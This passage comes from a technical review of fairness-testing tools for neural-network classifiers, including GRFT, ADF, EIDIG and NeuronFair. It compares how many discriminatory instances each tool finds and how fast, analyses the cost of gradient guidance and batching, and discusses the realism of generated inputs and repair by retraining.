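The full study covered 261 networks. Five were the ordinary ones, 64 were versions that Quan and colleagues had repaired to make them fairer, and 192 were quantized, meaning they stored their numbers at lower precision so they could run on small devices.

The next table compares GRFT with the best of the other tools on each kind of repaired network. Multitask training penalizes the network if a second classifier can recover the protected attribute from its internal features. Faire adds layers that weaken neurons linked to protected attributes, CARE adjusts the weights of neurons it identifies as faulty, and RULER uses two-stage adversarial training.

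| Repair | GRFT | Best other tool | GRFT's time | EIDIG's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on discriminatory instances | 147,134 | 46,161 (ADF) | 59 s | 9,265 s |
| Retraining with flipped protected values | 7,217 | 2,011 (NeuronFair) | 50 s | 2,716 s |
| Multitask training | 575,645 | 345,710 (EIDIG) | 114 s | 14,054 s |
| Faire | 278,344 | 90,542 (ADF) | 84 s | 8,728 s |
| CARE | 196,784 | 85,937 (NeuronFair) | 87 s | 6,150 s |
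| RULER | 196,444 | 68,528 (NeuronFair) | 90 s | 7,368 s |

(The averages for multitask training cover only three datasets. On the other two, the repaired networks gave every input the same label, so there was nothing to find.)

GRFT had the highest average on every kind of repaired network, though it again trailed on the bank data in four of the six cases. On the bank network repaired with CARE, for example, it found 98,223 instances, while NeuronFair found 172,961. On the COMPAS network repaired with Faire, ExpGA found 4,021 instances and GRFT found 468. In a third supplement, *Performance of GRFT across Vanilla and Repaired Models*, Quan and colleagues claim only that GRFT led in most combinations, which fits the data better than the claim in the paper.

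GRFT's lead over EIDIG was largest on the networks retrained with flipped values, the fairest in the table, where it found 7,217 instances to EIDIG's 840. Quan and colleagues suggest that fairer networks have smoother gradients, which guide the search less well. Much of the difference comes from the global phase, where EIDIG averaged 59 starting instances and the published average for GRFT is 2,652. GRFT's average is probably too high, because its entry for the bank data, 7,931, equals its total for both phases. The other four datasets average about 1,330, still more than 20 times EIDIG's average.

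The large difference may instead be due to the number of attempts. GRFT may try about 1,000 variants of each seed, while EIDIG may try ten. Even if only 0.2% of variants were discriminatory, 1,000 independent random variants would include at least one discriminatory one for 86% of seeds.

Quan and colleagues conclude that quantization generally makes networks less fair, and that higher levels of quantization produce more discriminatory instances. Their results for the networks retrained with flipped values only partly support this. GRFT found more instances after full quantization in ten of sixteen cases and fewer in the other six. The credit network changed most, with the total for age rising from 16,572 to 62,142. But the total was already 65,763 at 1%, the lowest level, so the increase did not grow with the level.

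### Images and text

For images, Quan and colleagues tested a network that detects smiles in celebrity photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. They switched gender using NeuronFair's method. GRFT then adjusted 10 to 50 pixels at a time by the smallest possible amount.

| Tool | Discriminatory images | Time | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADF | 16 | 3,501 s | 219 |
| EIDIG | 16 | 3,526 s | 220 |
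| NeuronFair | 87 | 2,640 s | 30 |
| LIMI | 75 | 647 s | 8.6 |
| GRFT | 543 | 2,879 s | 5.3 |

In this experiment, Quan and colleagues tested only the genetic search, because the local phase would have produced images that differed from the starting ones by just a few pixels. GRFT was about 40 times as fast as ADF and less than twice as fast as LIMI, a much smaller advantage than on tabular data. As with NeuronFair's images, the pixel changes may not alter the person's apparent gender.

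On film reviews, GRFT replaced words with similar ones and found 298 discriminatory texts in 1,545 seconds, while ExpGA found 8 in 1,764 seconds. Quan and colleagues left out the other tools, saying that they do not support text. But Zhang and colleagues had published a version of ADF for text, and including it would have made the comparison with gradient-guided search much more informative.

### Swapping one phase at a time

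The main experiment changes both phases at once, so it cannot show whether a random local search works well. Quan and colleagues therefore combined phases from different tools. They used 1,000 seeds from the census data, ten global rounds and only 100 local trials per starting instance, and averaged three runs.

| Global phase | Local phase | Instances | Time | Instances per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
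| Genetic | Random | 13,079 | 1.79 s | 7,317 |
| Genetic | NeuronFair | 19,738 | 2,496.92 s | 7.9 |
| Genetic | EIDIG | 23,039 | 705.82 s | 32.6 |
| EIDIG | Random | 2,340 | 22.43 s | 104 |
| NeuronFair | Random | 1,944 | 28.58 s | 68 |

The first three rows use the same global phase and the same number of trials per starting instance, so they differ only in the local search. The gradient-guided local phase of EIDIG found 76% more instances than random steps did, and NeuronFair's found 51% more. Gradient guidance therefore improves the local search when the number of trials is fixed. The true advantage is probably larger, because each total presumably includes the same starting instances. If there were about 5,000 of them, as on the census data in the main experiment, EIDIG's local phase found 2.2 times as many new instances as the random one.

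But with EIDIG's local phase, the search took 394 times as long as the random version. Quan and colleagues conclude that random search finds more in the same time, although they calculated this from the rates instead of running the tools for equal times. The calculation could be misleading if the random search soon ran out of new instances, but the main experiment suggests that it does not. With 1,000 local trials instead of 100, GRFT found at least 222,461 instances for every choice of census attributes, nearly ten times as many as EIDIG's local phase found here in 706 seconds. The two experiments may not be fully comparable, because ten times as many trials would not normally give 17 times as many instances.

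Comparing the first row with the last two shows the effect of the global phase. Replacing the genetic search with EIDIG's cut the total from 13,079 to 2,340, even though the run took more than twelve times as long. The swap also changes the number of local trials, because each starting instance gets 100. On the census data in the main experiment, the genetic search averaged 5,072 starting instances and EIDIG's averaged 526. If the same was true here, the random local search found about 1.6 new instances around each of the genetic search's starting points and 3.4 around each of EIDIG's. The genetic search's advantage would then come from its larger number of starting instances.

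The comparison lacks a sixth combination, with EIDIG's method in both phases. It would have shown whether gradients help the local phase as much with few starting instances as with many.

### How much the tools' results overlap

Quan and colleagues also compared the instances that GRFT, ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair found from 1,000 census seeds. GRFT found 72,729 instances that none of the other three found, and only 259 that it shared with them. They attribute this to GRFT exploring a broader part of the input space.

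A small overlap would be likely even if all the tools explored the same part of the input space. At a base rate of 3.14%, about 151 million of the possible census inputs are discriminatory. If one tool picked 73,000 of these at random and another picked 50,000, they would share about 24. The 259 shared instances may be more than chance would produce, perhaps because the tools searched around the same seeds. The small overlap mainly shows that every tool finds a tiny fraction of the discriminatory instances.

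### Choosing better seeds

Seeds differ greatly in how many instances they lead to. In *FIPSER*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried three random seeds on a heart-disease dataset with age as the protected attribute. The seeds led to 0, 1,707 and 6,468 discriminatory pairs. Yet in their 2023 overview, Mamman and colleagues counted only one study of how to select seeds.

In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) look for seeds that are already discriminatory. Their method, I&D, trains a second network on the same training data with the protected values changed and the labels kept. For an attribute with two values, the second network learns roughly the opposite effect of that attribute, so its label for a record tends to match the first network's label for the same record with the other value. Records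 on which the two networks disagree are therefore likely to be discriminatory. I&D checks these records, then groups them by SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It draws seeds from each group in turn to keep them varied.

With I&D, 41.5% of 1,000 seeds were discriminatory, compared with 11.2% from clusters and 4.1% from random draws. I&D took 2.7 seconds on average. It may be more elaborate than needed for attributes with few values, because a tester could check every record directly. Checking gender on the 32,561 census records that Ma and colleagues used would take 65,122 runs of a small network and no training.

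Ma and colleagues then gave I&D's seeds to four existing tools, with limits of 100 seeds and 100 local trials around each starting instance.

| Tool | Instances with its own seeds | Instances with I&D's seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 123 | 3,225 |
| Symbolic Generation | 371 | 415 |
| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 |
| EIDIG | 3,097 | 4,285 |

The average rose from 1,803 to 3,038, mostly because of Aequitas. ADF gained only 17% and EIDIG 38%, presumably because their global phases can already turn many ordinary seeds into discriminatory instances. Given the same good seeds, Aequitas found about three quarters as many instances as ADF, although it uses no gradients. ADF's original 29-fold lead over Aequitas in this experiment was therefore largely due to its better starting points. This agrees with Quan and colleagues' swaps, in which changing the global phase affected the total much more than changing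 the local phase.

FIPSER ranks the records instead of looking for discriminatory ones. It prefers records whose output is sensitive to the protected attribute, and outliers, which it assumes lie closer to the decision boundary. That assumption is doubtful, since an unusual applicant may be far above the threshold. Still, with 100 seeds, the ranking increased the number of pairs found by an average of 46.5% over random seeds and 48.3% over clustered ones, so clustering was slightly worse than drawing at random. The gains were 88% for EIDIG and 9% for NeuronFair, which already succeeded from almost every seed. The number of pairs per second rose by only 6.7% over clustered seeds. FIPSER found more pairs mainly because more of its seeds reached the local phase, which then ran for longer.

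Two other approaches try to search beyond the neighborhoods of a few seeds. In *Beyond the Seeds*, Mamman, Basri and colleagues (2024) argue that searches around seeds overlook discrimination near inputs that seem fair. When their tool, FairBS, generates an input that is not discriminatory, it looks for a small change that flips the label. Such a change moves the input just across the decision boundary, where discriminatory instances are more likely. They report finding 13.44 times as many discriminatory instances as existing seed-based methods, 14.51 times as fast.

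*Cobweb* (Guo, Zhao and Song, 2025) keeps the genetic algorithm but changes its first population and its objectives. GRFT's first population consists of variants of one record, so its members are close together, whereas Cobweb maximizes the distances between members to spread them over the input space. The search then aims both to find discrimination and to move into regions where it has found few discriminatory instances so far. On seven tabular datasets with fixed numbers of queries, Guo and colleagues report average gains of about 1.6 times in effectiveness and 2.9 times in efficiency over earlier black-box tools, and higher scores on three measures of diversity.

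## Why the studies disagree about the cost of gradients

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues called the time ADF spends on gradients "negligible" on tabular data. In the swap experiment they published in 2025, Quan and colleagues replaced random local steps with EIDIG's gradient-guided ones, and the run took 394 times as long. Both teams tested small fully connected networks on census data. Their findings are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with a slow tool, while Quan and colleagues compared EIDIG with a very fast one. Most of the 394-fold difference seems to come from how the programs pass inputs to the network, and only a small part from the gradients.

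### The break-even rule

Suppose that one trial of a random search takes c seconds and that its yield is y_r. Gradient guidance adds g seconds to each trial and changes the yield to y_g. The random search then finds y_r / c instances per second and the guided one y_g / (c + g), so guidance pays only if

y_g / y_r > 1 + g / c.

Guidance is worthwhile only if it multiplies the yield by more than it multiplies the time per trial. If it doubles the yield, it is worthwhile as long as computing the gradients takes less time than the rest of the trial. For a tool such as EIDIG, which computes gradients only once every k trials, g becomes g / k.

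Because a yield cannot exceed 1, guided search finds fewer discriminatory inputs than random search with the same compute whenever y_r is above c / (c + g). For example, if gradients triple the compute per trial and more than a third of random steps succeed, random search finds more even if every guided step succeeds.

The rule is easier to satisfy when finding starting instances takes time. If each instance takes s seconds to find and then gets T local trials, the right side becomes 1 + Tg / (s + Tc). With 1,000 trials, c = 1 millisecond and g = 2 milliseconds, guidance has to triple the yield if finding starting instances takes no time, but a 40% higher yield is enough if each takes four seconds to find.

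The rule depends on g / c, not on g alone, so computing the same gradient can slow the search only slightly in one program and severely in another.

### ADF's timings on tabular data

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that ADF took between a seventh and a half as long as earlier tools. The next table shows the times used in the comparison with Aequitas. The last two columns show each time divided by the number of distinct inputs the tool would need for 1,000 hits, calculated from its success rate in the full runs.

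| Dataset and attribute | Aequitas, time for 1,000 hits | ADF, time for 1,000 hits | Aequitas, per input | ADF, per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 173 s | 59 s | 18 ms | 31 ms |
| Census, race | 129 s | 66 s | 11 ms | 27 ms |
| Census, gender | 158 s | 79 s | 14 ms | 14 ms |
| Bank, age | 191 s | 107 s | 52 ms | 56 ms |
| Credit, age | 176 s | 65 s | 68 ms | 38 ms |
| Credit, gender | 156 s | 103 s | 24 ms | 24 ms |

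On average, ADF took 49% of the time Aequitas took to find the same number of discriminatory inputs, and its success rate was 2.24 times as high. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.10, so ADF took about 10% longer per generated input. Zhang and colleagues used essentially this reasoning to call the overhead of gradients "negligible".

Individual cases vary widely around the average. For race on the census data, an ADF input took 2.4 times as long as an Aequitas input. For age on the credit data, it took little more than half as long, which the time spent computing gradients cannot explain. Some of this variation may come from the way the figures were calculated, since duplicates are rarer in the first 1,000 hits than in a full run. The timings also vary within the same paper. In the 500-second comparison with Symbolic Generation, ADF needed 117 to 145 seconds per 1,000 instances. At that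 speed it would still have beaten Aequitas in all six cases, but by only 9% to 28%.

Both tools in the table are strikingly slow. A network with 13 inputs and five hidden layers of 256 units, the largest size that Du and Chen used, needs about 266,000 multiplications to label an input. A modern processor does that in well under a millisecond. Most of the 11 to 68 milliseconds must therefore be overhead, such as calling the machine-learning library and moving data to and from the graphics card. Computing a gradient adds little time compared with this overhead, so c in the rule was large.

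This kind of overhead depends on the code, so rewriting the tools can change their ranking. ADF was twice as fast as Aequitas in the original comparison, but Wang and colleagues reimplemented Aequitas, and their averages imply that it then found about 2.4 times as many instances per second as ADF. Zheng and colleagues reported that NeuronFair needed 26% of Aequitas's time, 49% of ADF's and 79% of EIDIG's. But in the experiments by Quan and colleagues, NeuronFair took 243 seconds per 1,000 instances on ordinary networks, three times as long as EIDIG.

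### Gradients cost more on text

Gradients are slow to compute in a recurrent network because backpropagation has to go back through a comment one word at a time. With the LSTM network on the Wikipedia comments, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.184 seconds for the gradient computation in a local step and 0.041 seconds for the remaining steps. In the global phase, the gradient computation took 0.454 seconds and the remaining steps took 0.060 seconds.

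Taken at face value, these figures mean that a local trial took 5.5 times as much computation with gradients as without. The limit c / (c + g) is then 18%, far below the share of random local texts on that network that were already discriminatory, which was more than 80%. Guidance therefore could not have justified its extra computation in the local phase, where it found only about 12% more texts per starting instance. It did not do so in the global phase either, since gradients made a step take 8.6 times as much computation and gave 4.4 times as many instances.

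Yet full searches took similar times. Zhang and colleagues timed how long each method needed to find 5,000 discriminatory texts, and random replacement was faster in 10 of the 16 cases. They report that it took 2.9% less time on average, but the times they list average 1,109 seconds for random replacement and 1,198 for ADF, which is about 7% less.

The likely reason is that the 0.041 seconds leaves out the check. For religion on the same network, random replacement took 0.108 seconds per discriminatory text, although 89% of its distinct texts were discriminatory. Both methods run the check, which raises c and brings the time for a guided trial closer to that for a random one. The 0.184 seconds quoted for the gradients alone cannot hold for every trial either, because ADF took only 0.149 seconds per text in that case.

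ADF was faster in all four cases that tested for country but in only two of the other twelve, which supports this explanation. The list for country has 160 entries, so each miss takes 159 extra runs of the network, and avoiding misses saves more time. Random replacement also had some of its lowest success rates for country, which left more room for guidance to improve them.

The rule also applies to a choice between two guided searches. In ADF's global phase, HotFlip found 2.35 times as many instances as ASC, but its iterations took 4.8 times as long on average (3.95 seconds against 0.83). This suggests that ASC found about twice as many instances per second, though the estimate is rough because a search that succeeds early uses fewer iterations.

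### Forward and backward passes

Ignoring software overhead, an input gradient takes about two passes through the network, one forward and one backward, while labeling an input takes only the forward pass. In the forward pass, which runs from the first layer to the last, a layer with n inputs and m outputs multiplies its inputs by m × n weights. In the backward pass, backpropagation multiplies by the same weights in the opposite direction. Training a network also requires a calculation for the weights, but an input gradient doesn't.

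Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why MAFT is nearly as fast as EIDIG. MAFT's estimate takes two forward passes, and a forward pass usually takes about as long as a backward one.

The check takes up to one pass for each combination of protected values. ADF also computes two gradients per local trial, which adds four passes. A candidate that turns out not to be discriminatory needs the full check, so the total is one pass for each combination plus four.

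| Protected attributes | Combinations | Passes, random step | Passes, ADF step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Age, in nine bands | 9 | 9 | 13 | 1.4 |
| Gender, race and age | 90 | 90 | 94 | 1.04 |

So for gender, ADF has to triple the yield to match the efficiency of random search, while for all three attributes together almost any improvement is enough. A program could save two of the four extra passes by reusing the forward-pass results from the previous check, which would lower the ratio for gender to 2.0.

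EIDIG reuses gradients, so computing them adds little computation. If half the trials succeed, it computes a new pair of gradients about once every 62 trials. For gender, that adds four passes to the other 124, or 3%.

Wang and colleagues also timed the gradients directly. Every tool computed 1,000 gradients in less than ten seconds, except the version of MAFT that perturbs one feature at a time. They call this computation a minor part of the search, which is true of EIDIG and MAFT but not necessarily of ADF, which needs far more than 1,000 gradients. ADF's local phase on the bank data could require 1.7 million, which would take nearly five hours at ten milliseconds each.

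### Batching

A machine-learning library can label one input or thousands in a single call. Each call has a fixed overhead, whatever the number of inputs, so the total time is roughly

(number of calls × overhead per call) + (number of inputs × computation per input).

Suppose a program runs 5,000 local searches of 1,000 steps each, with an overhead of one millisecond per call and one microsecond of computation per input. Labelling the five million candidates one by one takes about 5,005 seconds. Labelling them 5,000 at a time requires only 1,000 calls and takes six seconds, which is more than 800 times faster, although the network does the same calculations.

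The same difference separates MAFT's batched gradient estimates from its slow loop version.

Quan and colleagues attribute GRFT's speed to two things, that it works in batches and that it computes no gradients. The steps of a single local search must run in order, but searches from different starting instances are independent, so a program can advance thousands of them together. In each round it changes one feature in every row of a matrix, labels all the rows and their counterparts, keeps the hits and restores the misses.

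They did not batch the gradient-guided tools. Their supplement *efficiency of grft* explains that those tools choose their changes from the gradients of input pairs, "making batch processing a challenge". This is a problem of programming rather than principle. Let x_1 to x_K be the rows of a matrix, and add up the network's outputs for all of them:

F = f(x_1) + f(x_2) + … + f(x_K).

Only one term of F depends on row k, so the gradient of F with respect to that row is the gradient of f(x_k). One backward pass from F therefore computes the gradients for all rows. This fails if a layer mixes the rows, as some normalization layers do during training, but they normally stop doing so when the network is in use. The remaining work in ADF and EIDIG is to compare signs, compute weights and draw a feature, which a program can do for all rows with matrix operations. In EIDIG, searches may need new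 gradients at different times, but the program can select the rows that need them.

Batched gradients are also routine elsewhere, such as in training networks. The third version of *Foolbox*, a Python library for adversarial attacks (the technique that ADF adapts), advertises "real batch support". Rauber (2020), in *Foolbox Native*, describes that version as much faster than the first two. Some of the speedup may not come from batching, because the rewrite also replaced NumPy, the numerical library that the older versions used.

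### How much of the gap comes from the gradients

Quan and colleagues note that their times look longer than those in earlier papers because they timed the whole search, not just the first 1,000 instances. That explains little of the gap, since GRFT still found about 400 times as many instances per second as EIDIG.

Comparing the time per local trial separates the causes better. The next table shows the average times divided by 1,000 trials for each starting instance. These times include the global phase, which makes up only a small part of the trials for ADF and EIDIG.

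| Tool | Starting instances | Total time | Time per local trial | Gradients in the local phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRFT | 3,848 | 68 s | 0.018 ms | none |
| EIDIG | 434 | 11,457 s | 26 ms | a new pair only after five hits in a row |
| ADF | 361 | 40,573 s | 112 ms | a new pair in every trial |

EIDIG's trials took about 1,500 times as long as GRFT's, even though EIDIG computes few gradients. ADF's took about four times as long as EIDIG's. ADF and EIDIG differ mainly in how often they compute gradients, so a factor of four is a fair estimate of how much fresh gradients slow unbatched code. The estimate may be somewhat high, because ADF also has to backpropagate through the loss function. Most of the factor of 1,500 must therefore come from something other than gradients.

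The swap experiment supports the same conclusion. If the genetic search supplied about 5,000 starting instances, as it did on the census data in the main experiment, then EIDIG's local phase made about half a million trials (100 around each instance) in 706 seconds, or 1.4 milliseconds per trial.

The run that combined EIDIG's global phase with random local steps shows how much of this the gradients could account for. The whole run took 22.4 seconds. If 474 of its 1,000 seeds failed, as in the main experiment, those seeds alone used 4,740 rounds of two gradients each, so a round took at most 4.7 milliseconds. Even if half of the trials in EIDIG's local phase succeeded, that phase needed about 13,000 pairs of gradients, which would take at most 62 of the 706 seconds. Fewer than half probably succeeded, since fewer than 4% of the trials produced a new instance. The rest of the time presumably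 went on choosing features and checking candidates one at a time.

On this evidence, computing gradients took less than a tenth of EIDIG's local search time, so it accounts for only a small part of the 394-fold slowdown. The estimate depends on the number of starting instances, which Quan and colleagues do not give for this experiment, and assumes that EIDIG reused its gradients as published.

Other timings fit this account. ExpGA computes no gradients, yet it took nearly twice as long as EIDIG on the ordinary networks. On celebrity photographs, where the network was the much larger ResNet-50, EIDIG's whole run took only 1.2 times as long as GRFT's. Each call involves far more computation on ResNet-50, so the fixed overhead matters less. The comparison is inexact because GRFT tries a whole population of variants for each seed.

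### Yield in the main experiment

The published totals also show how productive the trials were. For each dataset, the local yield is the average total minus the starting instances, divided by 1,000 trials per starting instance. On the census data, EIDIG found 194,055 instances from 526 starting instances:

(194,055 − 526) / 526,000 = 36.8%.

GRFT found 476,989 from 5,072, which gives 9.3%.

| Dataset | EIDIG, local yield | GRFT, local yield | Ratio |
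|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 36.8% | 9.3% | 4.0 |
| Bank | 44.7% | 3.2% | 14 |
| Credit | 41.0% | 7.1% | 5.8 |
| COMPAS | 0.21% | 0.04% | 5.6 |
| LSAC | 22.6% | 11.9% | 1.9 |

The ratios overstate the benefit of gradients because a duplicate counts as a trial but not as a find, and GRFT's closely spaced starting instances probably led to many duplicates. In the swap experiment, both kinds of local search had the same starting instances, so its estimate of about 2.2 is better, although it comes from one dataset and 100 trials per starting instance.

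The calculation also averages over attributes, and some of the published counts contain errors. On the bank data, ADF is listed with 236 starting instances, which allow a total of at most 236,236, but its reported total is 236,844. The paper's text and tables also give different averages for GRFT's local finds, so the yields here come from the tables.

On the networks retrained with flipped protected values, the advantage of guidance was much less consistent. EIDIG's local yield was higher than GRFT's on the census data (0.57% against 0.41%) and the credit data (3.7% against 0.51%). GRFT's was slightly higher on the law-school data (0.32% against 0.26%) and also higher on COMPAS, where EIDIG had only five starting instances. Quan and colleagues suggest that smoother gradients guide the search less well, which would explain such results, but the counts are too small to establish this.

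### Which search wins per trial, per query and per second

For ordinary networks, gradient-guided local search found more discriminatory inputs per trial than random search on all five datasets. It still found about 2.2 times as many when both searches started from the same instances.

Whether guided search finds more instances per query than random search depends on how often the tool estimates its gradients. For gender on the census data, estimating a new pair in every trial would multiply MAFT's queries by 14, far more than guidance adds to the yield. But MAFT reuses its estimates as EIDIG does, so if half the trials succeed, it needs only about 22% more queries than random steps. A search with twice the yield would then find well over the random search's number of instances per query. This assumes that MAFT's steps are about as productive as EIDIG's, which is plausible because the two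 found similar numbers of instances.

As published, GRFT finds hundreds of times as many discriminatory instances per second as the other tools, so a tester choosing among them today should probably use it. If every tool worked in batches, though, random steps might no longer win. Counting only passes through the network, EIDIG's local phase would take a few percent more computation than random steps and find about twice as many new instances, so it should win. Its real lead would be smaller, because drawing features from a separate set of probabilities for each row also takes time, and on networks this small that might take as long as running the network.

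The comparison with random search would be closer for ADF. With the same starting instances, ADF found 10% to 15% more discriminatory inputs than EIDIG, which suggests a yield about 2.5 times that of random steps. That would not make up for needing three times the computation for gender, but it would make up for the extra computation for age. If the program kept the results of its forward passes, ADF would be slightly more efficient than random search for gender as well.

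### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

These predictions need an experiment, and it would have to control more than the existing ones do:

- Every method should test the same networks, with the same feature codes and protected values, because the number of protected combinations changes the cost of a check.
- Comparisons of local phases should begin from the same starting instances, and comparisons of global phases should use the same local search.
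- All the methods should run on the same computer and library, in batches of the size that suits each one best.
- The clock should cover everything, including clustering, failed seeds and the training of any surrogate or generative model.
- Duplicates should count once across the whole run, and the experimenters should publish the numbers of trials, forward passes and backward passes, so that others can work out the yield and the cost separately.
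- Each method should get the same amount of time, with a running count of its finds. Dividing a total by its running time is not enough, because the yield falls as neighborhoods run out.

A much smaller experiment could measure the value of the gradients. It would change EIDIG's local phase to choose every feature with equal probability and skip the gradient computation. The result would be a random local search that runs in the same code with the same overhead, so any difference in finds per second between the two versions would come from the gradients.

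## Whether the inputs found are realistic and useful

A single discriminatory pair proves that a network uses the protected attribute. The value of finding another hundred thousand pairs depends on what a developer does with them. Many may describe people who could not exist, and the number found is a poor measure of how unfair the network is. Developers can use the pairs to train a fairer network, but simpler repairs have worked better.

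### Permitted values in impossible combinations

Clipping keeps each feature within its range but treats the features separately, so it allows a teenager with a doctorate.

Changing the protected attribute can also create an impossible input, even when the search starts from a real record. For example, the census data has a family relationship feature that includes the value "husband", so changing only the gender in a husband's record produces a female husband. The network has had little or no training on such records, so its label for one is weak evidence of how it treats women. HyFair, the tool in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, excludes this case with a hand-written rule, but the paper acknowledges that other unrealistic counterparts may remain.

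Both obvious ways to avoid unrealistic inputs such as female husbands have drawbacks. If the tester forbids them, the program cannot test husbands' records for gender discrimination, because those records have no female counterpart. If the program changes "husband" to "wife" along with the gender, two features differ, and the relationship code may have changed the label instead of the gender.

Quan and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic inputs could produce false positives and overstate discrimination. To check, they used each tool to generate inputs from 1,000 census seeds. The average cosine distance between a generated input and the original data ranged from 0.038 to 0.058 across the tools, and was 0.046 for GRFT. The maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much the generated inputs as a whole differ from the real data, ranged from 0.007 to 0.014. Quan and colleagues conclude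 that all the tools preserve the original distribution.

These checks support only the weaker conclusion that GRFT's inputs are about as close to the data as those of the other tools. Cosine distance barely changes when a feature with small codes changes. In the discriminatory instance from the earlier census example (4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 39), changing the sixth feature from 2 to 0 gives a distance of 0.0006, about a seventieth of GRFT's average, even if the new combination is absurd. The step that replaced the missing country code in that example gives 0.093, twice the average. The discrepancy measure can also stay small when a minority of the inputs are impossible. Quan and colleagues give no figure for uniformly random inputs, which would have shown what a large value looks like.

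The difference between the tools was much clearer on photographs of faces. GRFT's changes averaged 8.25 in size (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), compared with 140 for LIMI and 283 to 292 for the gradient-guided tools.

Kitamura, Amasaki and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Individual Fairness Testing with Data Validity*, proposed making validity part of the test. Their preliminary evaluation suggested that many instances leading tools detect are invalid, and they argue that researchers should look for valid instances, not simply as many as possible. LIMI had already moved in this direction by generating candidates with a model trained on real records.

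Constraint solvers need explicit rules even more than random searches do, because a solver may return any combination of values that its formulas allow. Huang and colleagues note that the formulas must restrict each categorical feature to its permitted values, and that a feature encoded as several zero-or-one columns must have exactly one column set to one.

### Whether an unlikely input is a fault

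Unlikely inputs are arguably worth counting. A deployed network labels whatever it receives, and a combination of attribute values missing from a few thousand old records may still describe a future applicant. A discriminatory pair also shows that the protected attribute can decide the outcome, which the developer may want to prevent for any input. Software testers routinely report crashes on strange inputs for the same reason.

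A crash is a fault even when the input is unrealistic, but discrimination is a wrong done to a person, so a decision about a record that nobody could have harms no one. Networks also behave somewhat arbitrarily far from their training data, so a search that isn't confined to realistic inputs may find many label changes that have little to do with how the network treats applicants.

How much this dispute matters in practice depends on how much real records differ from the rest of the input space. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* reports the share of discriminatory instances in the full datasets and in 100,000 random inputs.

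| Dataset and attribute | Share of real records | Share of random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 2.74% | 0.65% |
| Census, race | 4.15% | 0.53% |
| Census, age | 21.64% | 3.65% |
| COMPAS, gender | 1.80% | 1.76% |
| COMPAS, race | 8.77% | 2.73% |
| COMPAS, age | 44.86% | 10.94% |
| Credit, gender | 2.60% | 7.43% |
| Credit, age | 2.90% | 8.77% |
| Bank, age | 1.12% | 6.67% |

For race on the census data, discriminatory instances were eight times as common among real records as among random inputs. For age on the bank data, they were one-sixth as common. A test that includes unlikely inputs can therefore make a network look more or less discriminatory than it is for actual people.

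A repair can improve one measure and worsen the other. After one repair of the census network for race discrimination, the share of discriminatory inputs fell from 0.53% to 0.33% among random inputs but rose from 4.15% to 5.56% among real records. Checking real records is the better way for a developer to learn how many applicants are affected, and it takes only a few runs of the network per record. Search is useful for finding plausible cases that the records lack.

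### Why a guided count is not a rate

The number of discriminatory instances a guided search finds depends on the search as well as the network, so it is a poor measure of whether a repair has worked.

A repair could remove 90% of a network's discriminatory instances but leave one dense cluster. A search that reaches the cluster can still run all its local trials there, so the number of instances it finds may hardly change. Another repair might leave the proportion of discriminatory inputs unchanged but move the decision boundary further from the seeds. If few seeds then reach the boundary within ten rounds, the search finds far fewer instances.

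*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* is also a good demonstration, because it ran four search tools on networks before and after repair. The next table shows the results for a credit network fine-tuned on records with flipped protected values. Each figure is the value after repair divided by the value before, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Measure | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
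| Share of random inputs | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Share of real records | 1.65 | 0.14 |
| ADF's count | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| EIDIG's count | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| NeuronFair's count | 5.79 | 0.02 |
| GRFT's count | 1.43 | 0.70 |

For gender, random sampling suggests that the repair removed 60% of the discrimination, but NeuronFair found almost six times as many discriminatory instances after the repair as before it. For age, NeuronFair found 98% fewer instances after the repair, while ADF found 20% more. The dataset has only 1,000 records, so the shares of real records are based on a few dozen people at most, but sampling error cannot explain why the tools' counts differ so much.

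The paper concludes that the search tools reveal defects "more precisely and effectively" than uniform sampling. They can be more effective, since they can find a pocket of discrimination that a random sample misses. But the claim that they are more precise is hard to justify, because two of them differ by a factor of 60 on the same repair.

### Retraining on the inputs found

Most papers on search propose adding the discriminatory instances to the training data. Huang and colleagues describe the usual procedure for ADF and EIDIG, in which the developer takes a random 5% of the generated instances, relabels them by majority vote, adds them to the original training set and retrains the network.

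Zhang and colleagues report that retraining on ADF's instances reduced discrimination by an average of 57.2% on tabular data and 60.2% on text. The figure for EIDIG was 80.03%. On the census network that Huang and colleagues examined, the share of sampled records that were discriminatory fell from 9.33% to 2.61% after retraining on ADF's instances and to 1.00% with EIDIG's. A version of EIDIG that never updated its gradients in the local phase achieved 1.24%, so updating them seems to matter little for retraining.

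These comparisons do not show whether the developer needed a search. A simpler repair is to train on copies of the real records with the protected values flipped and the labels kept, which requires no search, gradients or vote on labels.

Quan and colleagues compared this flipping with retraining on EIDIG's instances. They also tested their own repair, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_cls + λ · Σ F(x).

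L_cls is the ordinary classification loss, F(x) is the fitness function from GRFT's genetic search, the weight λ was 1, and the sum runs over real training records. Training therefore pushes the outputs for x and its counterparts together. In the worked example, F is about eleven times as large at u = 7 as at u = 15, so the penalty is largest near the decision boundary.

The table shows how many instances GRFT found in each kind of network, averaged over the protected attributes, and the average accuracy.

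| Dataset | Original | Retrained on EIDIG's instances | Flipped | Output-difference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 476,989 | 92,804 | 7,284 | 1,145 |
| Bank | 138,389 | 91,530 | 7,931 | 400 |
| Credit | 367,765 | 144,650 | 14,773 | 12,471 |
| COMPAS | 372 | 928 | 241 | 31 |
| LSAC | 545,584 | 405,760 | 5,858 | 206 |
| Average accuracy | 80.4% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 79.8% |

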